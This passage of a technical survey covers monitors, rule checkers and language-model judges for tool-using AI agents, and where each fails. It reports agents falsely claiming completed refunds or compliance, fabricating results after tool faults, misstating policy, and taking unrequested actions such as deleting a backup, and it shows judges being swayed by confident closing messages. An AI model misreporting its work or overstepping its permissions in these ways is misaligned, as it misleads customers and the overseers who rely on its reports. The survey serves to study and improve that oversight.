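A baseline from one model did not work for another. When calibrated on runs by Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor wrongly flagged 75% of healthy runs by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Calibrating it on Llama's own runs raised AUROC to 0.885. On the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected for AgentForesight, AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% threshold the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would. In that collection, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the error.

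The most worrying result is that the monitor did poorly on failures Dubey did not cause. In 30 undisturbed runs with the model's randomness turned up, the agent failed 11 times. It stopped without an answer in seven runs, made up a count in three, and mixed in unsupported material in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Across all 11 failures, its scores separated failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.31–0.42). Even with a baseline built at the same randomness setting, it gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven early stops with no false alarms.

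Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, and a planned follow-up on invented facts produced only two cases, short of Dubey's minimum of ten. Still, the eleven failures are the best evidence here on unprompted mistakes, and they suggest that detection rates for inserted disruptions are too optimistic.

### Whether repair helped

Dubey also tested whether an alarm could keep a run from failing, and task success rose from 52% to 73%. The gain came from fixed checks, not from the cumulative alarm. These checks recalculate a stated total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. On the same runs, they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms among 63 good runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63.

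For 55 wrong runs, Dubey returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Some of these attempts would succeed by luck, so one group got a fresh attempt with no further information.

| What the agent got after going back | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
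| The name of the failed check and the values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

After Dubey corrected for testing five options, only the last option clearly did better than a fresh attempt. Giving the agent the values didn't help further, although 26 of the 55 messages with values included the correct total. Across all 120 runs in the test, naming the failed check corrected 25 wrong runs and made no correct run wrong, because the checks had flagged no correct run.

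Repair after a statistical alarm was less successful. In 25 live runs with five kinds of disruption, the alarm fired 21 times and the system attempted a repair each time. Retrying fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had switched goals, and none of the others. Calling a broken tool again, for example, gives the same broken result. Stopping early still cut looping runs from 30 steps to 10.

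### Learning from past failures

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. A company that also keeps records of failures can train a monitor to predict them. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needed only the final result of each past run for this training, while Zhang and colleagues needed to know which step had caused each failure.

PrefixGuard converts each step into a standard record of the action, tool, arguments and result. A language model works out the conversion once, before training, and is not used during monitoring. A small network assigns each record to one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and a recurrent network updates the estimated risk of failure as events arrive. The operator chooses a *warning horizon*, which is the number of steps ahead that the estimate covers. A horizon of 3 gives the chance that the run will fail within three more steps, and an unlimited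 horizon gives the chance that it will fail at all.

Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on about 10% of successful runs. The table shows results for three of the benchmarks. WebArena tests web browsing and TerminalBench tests command-line work.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Average share of run remaining |
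|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 17% |
| tau2-bench | No limit | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55% |
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 4% |
| WebArena | No limit | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | No limit | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62% |

The last column shows how much of the run remained when the monitor caught the failure, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero. This matters as much as the number caught. One older method caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but with only 4–8% of the run remaining.

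The monitor may give long warnings partly because it recognizes difficult tasks. Every task in the test set also appeared in training, and TerminalBench's 34,397 runs cover only 89 tasks. The monitor could learn that agents usually fail a certain task and raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on new tasks or new agents.

A monitor trained on final results also learns to classify corrupt successes as good. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules about orders, stock and refunds, and found that 21 had broken at least one.

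AgentForesight tries to detect whether a *decisive error* has already happened, meaning a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. Its dataset has 1,158 good runs and 1,114 bad ones. In about 65% of the bad runs, the researchers inserted the error. In the rest, GPT-5.4 proposed which step was the decisive error, and repeated calls to the same model checked the proposal.

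One monitor is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of prefixes of a run that differ by one turn. It should output "continue" for the prefix that stops just before the error and raise an alarm for the one that includes it. The trained model wrongly flagged 4 of 169 good runs (2.4%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted for the same task without this training, flagged 43%, and GPT-4.1 flagged 86%.

| | PrefixGuard | AgentForesight |
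|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Success or failure of each run | The decisive step and responsible agent in each failure, and checked good runs |
| Cost per step | An update to a small network | A call to a 7-billion-parameter model, about 1 second on an H200 data-centre chip |
| Failures flagged | 51% to nearly 100% | 77% |
| Good runs flagged | 7–13% | 2.4% |
| Timing of the alarm | On average, 4–62% of the run remaining | Typically one turn after the decisive error |

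Nobody has tested PrefixGuard and AgentForesight on the same runs. PrefixGuard's false-alarm rate is based on all successful runs. For AgentForesight, Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs with tool errors or steps that didn't fit the plan. Those runs are probably the most likely to cause false alarms, so AgentForesight might flag more good runs in ordinary use than it did in testing.

PrefixGuard and AgentForesight also measure timing differently. PrefixGuard counts back from the end of the run, so an alarm can look early even if it comes ten steps after the error. AgentForesight counts from the labelled error. Of the 125 failures it caught, it raised the alarm on the same turn as the error in 40%, one turn later in 35%, later still in 22%, and before the error in 2%. GPT-4.1 raised half its alarms on failing runs before the labelled error, when the agent might not yet have gone wrong.

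Because AgentForesight flags a specific step, the agents can return to it and try again. When Zhang and colleagues did this with 163 failed runs, 107 (66%) succeeded, compared with 60% using DeepSeek-V4-Pro's alarms and 44% using GPT-4.1's. They did not include a comparison group that simply tried again, an approach that recovered 16% in Dubey's test. Many of the failed runs had been successful before the researchers inserted an error, so redoing the turn with the error had a good chance of working. Since all 163 runs were failures, the test did not measure the harm of interrupting successful runs.

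A wrong line in a mathematics problem is easy to undo because it has no effect outside the conversation. PrefixGuard and AgentForesight both read a step after it has happened, so even an alarm on the same turn would reach the coffee company after the order had gone to the supplier. The agent could then try to cancel the order. For an irreversible payment or deletion, the check has to happen after the agent requests the action and before the tool executes it.

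## Checking claims and steps against records and rules

A monitor can compare what the agent said, what it did and what the rules allowed, rather than measure how unusual a run is. A mismatch means something is wrong, even on the agent's first run or when every run fails in the same way. This check would catch the coffee agent's wrong product code on the first order, but someone has to supply the records and write the rules.

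### An airline refund, checked four ways

Consider five hypothetical runs that all end with the message from Advani's example, in which an airline agent reports a $686 refund. A monitor can compare the message with the agent's calls to the refund tool, the database after the run, and the airline's policy.

| Run | Call to the refund tool | Database afterwards | Airline's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
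| A | $686, accepted | $686 refund | Refund allowed | Correct |
| B | None | No refund | Refund allowed | The agent claimed something it never did |
| C | $686, accepted | No refund | Refund allowed | The booking system lost the refund |
| D | $668, accepted | $668 refund | Refund allowed | The customer heard the wrong amount |
| E | $686, accepted | $686 refund | Ticket not refundable | The agent broke a rule |

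The monitor can catch runs B and D from the trajectory alone, because the message doesn't match the calls. Run C's trajectory shows no problem, so the monitor has to query the database. In run E the message, the call and the database all match, so the monitor has to check the policy to find the problem.

Even run A could break a rule. Under the airline policy in *tau-bench*, the customer-service benchmark that preceded tau2-bench, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the policy.

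The booking software may not enforce such rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that tau2-bench's airline policy warns twice that the booking system doesn't check its own cancellation rules. A well-formed request to cancel therefore succeeds whether or not the ticket qualifies. On these airline tasks, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of failures were silent and left the database in the wrong state.

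An agent's claim that it followed a policy is poor evidence that it did. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents that had to follow a long company handbook. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated.

### Four integrity checks

Cao and colleagues, whose audit found the corrupt successes described earlier, treat an agent's reads, writes and messages as separate kinds of action because each can go wrong differently. A read can expose data the customer has no right to see, a write can make a database change that the rules forbid, and a message can misinform the customer without changing the database.

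In slightly simplified notation:

```
R_t, W_t, C_t   the agent's reads, writes and messages at step t
P               the policy and the agent's instructions
D_t             everything the tools have returned up to step t
```

| Check | Condition at every step t | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | (R_t, W_t, C_t) satisfies P | The agent did only what the rules allow |
| Policy faithfulness | policy claims in C_t ⊆ P | The agent described the rules correctly |
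| Execution consistency | action claims in C_t ↔ (R_t, W_t) | The agent's account of its actions matches its calls |
| Data faithfulness | data in C_t ⊆ D_t | The prices, dates and other facts it gave came from the tools |

Each check scores the whole run 1 or 0, so one false statement in a long conversation is enough for a 0. Run B fails execution consistency and run E fails policy compliance. Run C passes all four checks because the tool reported success and the agent repeated it, so the checks can't replace inspecting the final database.

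One run by Mistral-Large-3 got full marks from the benchmark even though the customer paid about three times the agreed price. The customer wanted to move from basic economy to economy. The agent quoted a difference of $69 without looking up the new fare, the customer agreed, and the system then charged $209. The final booking matched what the benchmark expected. The quote fails data faithfulness, and the charge fails policy compliance because the customer had agreed to a different amount.

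Cao and colleagues also say that the booking record listed the old fare as $161 and that the agent invented its figure of $131. That is doubtful, because the system charged $209, which is the new fare of $340 minus $131. The audit may have misread the price.

### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 acted as the *judge*, a language model that reads a trajectory and rates it. Besides the four integrity checks, it assessed whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. A success survived only if it passed all six:

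```
U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U          1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success, otherwise 0
I_pc ...   1 if the run passes that check, otherwise 0
```

| Domain and model | Successful runs | Successful and passed all six | Corrupt share of successes | Tasks that succeeded four times out of four | The same, with all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
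| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The reliability scores in the last two columns fall to between 2% and 24% because a single corrupt run in four attempts disqualifies the task. The checks also change the ranking. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's own measure but lower once the checks apply.

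Comparing claims with tool calls would have caught only a small part of the violations in the airline successes that the judge flagged. Failures of execution consistency made up 2–19% of those violations, depending on the model. Agents more often broke a rule, misstated one, or gave the customer wrong data. Kimi, for example, told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist.

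The corrupt share counts all violations equally, so it doesn't measure the rate of serious harm. One Kimi run failed because the agent said basic economy tickets can't be changed and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. That is a smaller problem than an extra $140 on a gift card. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

### How far to trust the audit

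The judge had a big advantage because it received the policy and the benchmark's correct outcome along with the transcript. An airline has its policy but doesn't have the correct outcome for a new customer request, so it would need a judge that can work without it. The next section covers such judges.

The authors read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94–95% of them for each model. In a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, they confirmed 89%. These figures measure precision. Nobody reports how many corrupt runs the judge passed as clean, so its recall is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and ranked best, and a review of flagged runs can't show whether it judged those runs too leniently.

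The manual review also found flaws in the benchmark. In one task, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a basic economy ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allows. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking.

The run got full marks only because of that accident. The task's written criteria require only that the old reservation stay unchanged, but the benchmark also compares the whole database with a single expected state. A new booking would have changed the database, and the run would have been scored as a failure. In other runs, the same signal cut off an action after the customer had agreed to it, so the simulator caused some of the apparent failures of execution consistency.

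### Rules about the order of steps

Some rules need no judge, because a program can test them on the recorded calls. Many concern order, such as "check permission before deleting a file". Engineers often write these in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives this example:

```
G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)
```

G means "at every step", so the formula forbids access to data at any step where the agent itself is not authenticated. The deletion rule has to look back at earlier steps:

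```
for every step t at which the agent calls delete(f),
there is an earlier step s < t at which
    the agent called check_permission(f)  and  the result was "allowed"
```

Both calls must concern the same file f, or permission for one file would count as permission for all the others. The rule must also test the result of the check, because a rule that tested only for the call would pass some of the failed runs in HANDBOOK.md. In those runs, the agent made the required check and retrieved every fact it needed for the right decision, then ignored the result.

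Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for enforcing rules like this while the agent runs. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. The deletion rule could look like this:

```
rule @permission_before_delete
trigger delete_file
check   !permission_granted
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer writes "permission_granted" as a small program that reads the user's request and the trajectory so far and returns true or false. When the agent requests a deletion, AgentSpec intercepts the request and runs that program before the tool can execute the deletion. If the agent has no permission, AgentSpec ends the run. A rule can also make AgentSpec ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a preset action.

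AgentSpec can also apply rules after a tool returns a result and when the agent tries to finish. The check at the finish is important for catching omissions. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) explains that a rule requiring something to happen eventually can't be broken until the run ends. A check before each call can stop a forbidden refund, but it can't show that a required refund has been omitted, because the agent might still make it.

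### What rule checkers achieved in tests

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent instructions covering 25 kinds of risk and checked the programs it wrote against a set of rules. For two kinds, the agent's code never contained the intended flaw. For the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%). On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test can't measure how well the rules cover risks that nobody has described.

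Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a whole run of the coding agent.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a stricter checker called Agent-C, whose rules can also refer to the live database. Before an agent opens an order, for example, Agent-C requires an earlier successful identification of the customer and confirms that the order belongs to that customer. If a call would break a rule, the model has to produce another one. They tested it on tau-bench:

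| Model and domain | Runs that kept the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |

Both agents scored perfectly for following the rules but completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. An agent can obey every rule and still book the wrong flight or give up early.

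The 100% follows almost by design, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks its encoded rules. But those rules can differ from the written policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The encoded rule, as Kamath and colleagues print it, accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. Unless the refund tool has its own check, a refund to a stranger's gift card would go through.

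A fairer test measures violations with rules that the checker doesn't use. *NOMOS* (2026) used a separate set of 27 handwritten rules for this, adding two of them only after an audit.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for the tools in tau2-bench and proved mathematically that their checker applies the rules as defined. Without the checker, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the records, in 28 runs (about 2% of the total), but they made none with it.

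Blocking calls slightly reduced task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker and 68.9% when it only refused forbidden calls. When the refusal also included the rule the call had broken, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without the checker.

The rules covered only the part of the policy that a program can enforce on tool calls. A language model judging the runs against the full policy flagged 9.7% of runs without the checker and still flagged 6.5% of runs with the checker and its explanations. Some of those flags are probably the judge's mistakes, but others will be problems that no check on tool calls can catch, such as a false statement to the customer.

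Sankar and colleagues' software also records the customer's confirmation itself, rather than relying on the agent to report it. It ties each confirmation to one exact proposal and lets the agent use it once. This could have prevented the $209 charge, but only if the proposal had included the price. The agent's call included the cabin and the gift card but no amount.

A company should keep its own record of what a checker blocks. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a language model to review each write, and a blocked call disappears from the trajectory, so anyone reading the trajectory later would not know that the agent had tried to make it.

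### When the facts are out of reach

A monitor can only check an agent against facts it can read. Agent-C depends on the tools' developers to provide functions that look up the relevant records, and many outside services don't offer any. For example, an airline can see that it sent a refund to a card processor but may not be able to see whether the money arrived.

Sometimes the facts needed to check an action are inside the company but in another system. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents that share a document in a way that seems reasonable from the conversation. Whether the sharing is allowed depends on who the recipient is and what the document is for, and the agent has no access to that information. A monitor that reads only the trajectory lacks it too. To judge the action, the monitor has to query the staff directory and the document's permissions.

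If a fact is missing, the checker has to either let the call through or block it. Sankar and colleagues block it. This is safer for refunds, but a broken lookup can then stop every refund the agent tries to make.

### When the policy is incomplete or ambiguous

Turning a short policy into rules needn't take long. *Soteria* (2026) reports that the work took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking rules that software had drafted. But an audit of its results found rules that were wrong or missing and had to be corrected.

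Other rules are hard to write as code. *PROBE* (2026) set 20 policies for a flight-booking agent. A program could check 16 of them, such as a limit on the number of passengers. The other four required a judgement about meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "Fine, whatever" counts as a yes.

Language models can help write the rules, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to encode a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that have unsafe results. The resulting rule banned all pouring, so a household robot could no longer water a plant. For dangerous file deletions, o1's rules sometimes covered only the files named in its examples. But in one retail test by Kamath and colleagues, rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 did as well as the handwritten ones, probably in part because the retail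 policy was detailed.

A run can also break a policy even though each step passes its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) examines this problem in business workflows. If the coffee company requires approval for orders above 100 kg, an agent could place two 60 kg orders and pass the check both times. To catch this, the check would have to total the orders over a period, and somebody would have to choose its length.

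### When another route is legitimate

An agent can reach the right answer and still fail rules about the order of its tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with simple arithmetic tools, and derived the rules for each task from one reference solution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

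Some of those runs took real shortcuts, such as skipping a lookup. In others the model made several calls at once instead of one after another, which may be harmless if none of them depends on another's result. A rule taken from one good run can't distinguish the two. It is safer to require only the steps whose order matters, such as identifying the customer before opening an order.

How a checker responds to a violation also matters. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist, five of the seven models followed the rules better. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four of them, because they lost the chance to recover. On a real system, stopping halfway can also do damage. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight and the checker ends the run before the agent books the new one, the passenger has no flight.

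### The cost of checking every write

Confirming that a write took effect requires another read. In Cao and colleagues' tests, agents averaged about seven to nine tool calls per run. If two of eight calls are writes, reading the database after each write adds two calls, a 25% increase. That is usually acceptable for a company's own database, but it can be slow or expensive with an outside service that limits requests or charges for each one.

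The result of a check can also depend on when the monitor reads the record. Some systems take seconds to copy a change to all their servers, and a card refund can take days. A monitor that reads too early will report a refund as missing when it is on its way, while one that waits may find a real failure only after the customer has left. Another person or program could change the record between the check and the write. Kamath and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, which is reasonable in a benchmark but risky in a busy booking system.

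The read must also be unaffected by whatever caused the failure. Wu's diagnostic tools missed the 60-day backup failure because the block that caused it also affected them. If the airline's refund tool and the monitor both read a cache that records each request as complete, run C will pass the check. The monitor should read the payment ledger instead.

A company can save money by checking only the most important writes immediately. It might read back every payment, deletion and cancellation before the agent tells the customer that the job is done, and check a sample of the rest overnight. In the airline's case, the agent would tell the customer about a refund only after the monitor had found it in the ledger.

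## Language models that read a run for outcome and intent

A program can test whether an agent checked a permission before deleting a file, but it can't decide whether "Fine, whatever" meant yes or whether an old backup counted as trash. A language model judge can attempt both decisions because it reads the instruction and the trajectory as text and doesn't need a rule written for the case.

A company can ask a judge whether the run succeeded, and also whether the agent's actions were in line with what the user wanted and allowed. The answers can differ. Suppose the coffee agent cancels a standing order for decaffeinated beans to stay within the monthly budget, then orders the right washed beans. A judge that considers only the outcome would pass this run, even though nobody authorized the cancellation.

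### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

A judge's prompt contains the material to assess, the questions, and the required form of the answer. For this hypothetical run, a shortened prompt and answer might look like this:

```
Material
    instruction    "Stock is low. Buy 60 kg of washed Ethiopian beans."
    permissions    may place orders of up to 100 kg
    trajectory     check_stock, cancel_order, create_order, final message

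Questions
    outcome        Did the run achieve what the user asked for?
    actions        Did each action serve the request and stay within the permissions?

Answer
    outcome        yes    confidence 0.95
    actions        no     confidence 0.85
    evidence       cancel_order: the user never mentioned the standing order
```

The evidence line shows a reviewer where to look, and the company can use the confidence to rank runs and choose a threshold. In Advani's tests, for example, the judge returned only a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. "Completed" with a confidence of 0.9 became a failure score of 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence became a score of 0.9.

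Judging how an agent acted is harder than judging whether it reached its goal, partly because people disagree about what good conduct is. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared successive versions of a judge with human labels. In all three settings, the judge's verdicts agreed less with the human labels on how the agent had worked than on whether it had reached the goal.

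### Why a confident ending misleads judges

Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The judges had to separate about 95 false successes from about 105 real ones. Each judge worked with five prompts. Three of them also got the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions.

| What the judge received | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
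|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| The run without the agent's last message | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| The whole run and a checklist of five criteria | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| The run without any of the agent's messages | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| The whole run, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| The whole run and the task specification (three judges) | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in every row, but no combination exceeded 0.65. The result with the specification is the most surprising, because a judge that has the list of expected actions needs to do little more than compare it with the tool calls.

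Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on how the agent talked about its work. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with phrases such as "successfully" than to runs in which the agent admitted a problem or handed the customer over. Among failed runs, all the judges tended to rate honest failures as worse than false successes. A company that reviewed the highest-scoring runs first would therefore tend to see a refund the agent admitted it couldn't issue before one the agent falsely claimed to have issued.

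Confident wording can't be the whole explanation. Removing the last message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and removing all the agent's messages raised it to 0.61. With about 200 runs, differences this small could be due to chance.

A *word-frequency classifier* did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83. It counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in a run, gives less weight to those that are common across runs, and learns from labelled runs which ones are associated with false success. Advani tested it on tasks absent from its training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. A neural language model trained on the same labels scored no higher.

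The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled tau2-bench runs, while the judges were given no examples. The labels may also have helped it, because Advani had identified false successes by their closing phrases, whereas a true success could end in any words. A classifier could score better by recognizing those phrases without learning anything about whether a claim of success was true.

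Advani checked in two ways whether the classifier merely reproduced the labels, and the results make that unlikely. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier trained without the closing message scored 0.92, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the closing message alone. But the first check, and apparently the second, allowed runs of the same task to appear in both training and testing, so the classifier could have recognized tasks that agents often fail.

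The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the business. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 100 labelled false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain raised a linear version to 0.83, but the same additions lowered a decision-tree version to 0.54. A company would have to find and label its own failures before it could rely on either version.

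One of Advani's headline comparisons is misleading. Advani reports that when people review 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only 22% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

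The gap is wider on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but these scores don't measure how well either can tell true success from false, because every run in that test had failed. The test compared runs in which the agent had written "success" in the status field with runs in which it had written "fail", a difference anyone can find by reading the field. A judge that correctly rated every run a failure would have had no reason to rank one group above the other.

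### Tests of newer judges

All five judges in Advani's test predate 2026. Later tests give better results, but they use different tasks and prompts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents that operate a phone, and people labelled each run a success or a failure. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots of the run, agreed with the human label in 90.9% of cases. Judges that saw only the final screenshot were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points less accurate than the same models with up to 48. A close reading of two judges' mistakes found that one tended to reject successful runs and the other to accept failed ones. A company that changes its judge may therefore need a new threshold even if overall accuracy stays the same.

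Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, ran a harder test with newer models. They had people record themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, such as designing a logo with a triangle and one with another shape. They then swapped the instructions within each pair, so every mismatched recording showed competent, finished work that didn't meet the request. One judge, when shown no instructions, classified 98.9% of both the matched and the mismatched recordings as successful.

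The table gives results on the 528 most difficult recordings. Some judges received the whole recording at once. Others were agents that used tools to search through the screenshots and actions.

| Judge | How it read the recording | Good work accepted | Mismatches rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 72% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56% | 81% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 66% | 90% | 78% |
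| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 94% | 62% | 78% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen, so a judge's score depends on both the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5 had the best average but rejected 28% of the good runs, which would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms in a business where most runs are good. Lù and colleagues had selected these recordings because other models often misjudged them. On the easier recordings, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 93%.

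The judges were worst at identifying unrequested side effects. In one recording, the person finished a project-management task in Trello and Slack but posted the update to an all-staff channel, which the task didn't call for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. The requested work was done, so a judge had to detect one extra action among dozens of legitimate ones. The imaginary coffee agent that cancels a standing order would be hard to catch for the same reason.

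People made these recordings, so they contain no agent mistakes such as loops, gradual drift or false closing claims. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with Advani's. Rerunning Advani's test with current judges would show whether they still give too much credit to a confident ending.

Detailed questions seem to help language models judge runs. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked runs by Claude Opus 4.8 against a list of specific requirements instead of giving one overall verdict. Across 50 tasks, the judge disagreed with people on 3.6% of 941 decisions. When it assessed the same runs a second time, it disagreed with itself on 3.3%. Someone has to specify the requirements first, which is easier for a known procedure than for an unpredictable customer request.

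A cheaper judge can also be good enough if it has a good reference answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. On a benchmark that asks which of two answers is correct, they scored 67–85% on their own, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%. When they were given a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven of them reached 90–93%. Most of the testing was on single answers rather than runs, and on long inputs even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 percentage points. For long runs, a company might use a decision model for narrow checks, such as whether the final message gives the same amount as the refund call.

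### Giving the judge better evidence

A language model judge can't catch a mistake that leaves no trace in what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this on a simulated refund desk, using Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, as the judge. Each faulty run was a correct run with one fault inserted, such as a skipped eligibility check before a refund. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

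When the judge read only the request and the final reply, it flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the kind, and flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. The text was identical in both cases, so the judge was reacting to the type of request. When it read the whole run and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The judge's results depended on how the question was worded as well as on the evidence it saw. When the judge could read every step but had to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher on the faulty runs than on the matching correct ones. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. But the judge that checked steps often overlooked problems in the reply. It caught only 18% of the runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to the customer, and nearly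 all the runs it caught contained the same one of four invented sentences. These results support asking separately about the steps, the final message and the outcome.

The inserted faults were simple and the tools were few, so perfect detection is unlikely to carry over to real work. Still, in more realistic runs, a judge can detect when an agent's claim plainly contradicts its tool call. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email mentioned the attachment, but the tool call didn't include one, and the judge marked the requirement as unmet. The judge could generally identify such false claims.

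Sometimes the recorded run doesn't contain the fact needed to judge it, and the judge has to look elsewhere. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that read only the recorded run with judges that could also search the web, query a database or inspect files. Access to these tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. A judge with tools still has to decide what to check and interpret what it finds.

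A case from *VeriCUA* (2026) shows the benefit of inspecting the device after a run. A user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and claimed to be finished. Two judges that worked from the recorded run accepted the claim. A third rejected it after finding the three clips in the device's media store.

A judge can also correct an agent while it is still working. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gave agents tools that returned faulty results. In 6–26% of these runs, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. Adding a second model as a judge, which compared the agent's work with the tools' outputs and issued corrections, reduced these fabrications and helped more runs recover. Faults that returned partial data caused the most trouble because the agents tended to accept the data immediately, so the judge had to check results as they arrived,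 before the agent used them.

### Three meanings of intent

People use "intent" to mean three things, and a monitor needs different evidence for each. In Qu and colleagues' study, a coding agent deleted a needed backup while tidying a folder. The table applies each meaning to that case.

| Meaning | Evidence | In the folder example |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | The instruction, permissions and earlier messages | Remove the trash and keep anything needed |
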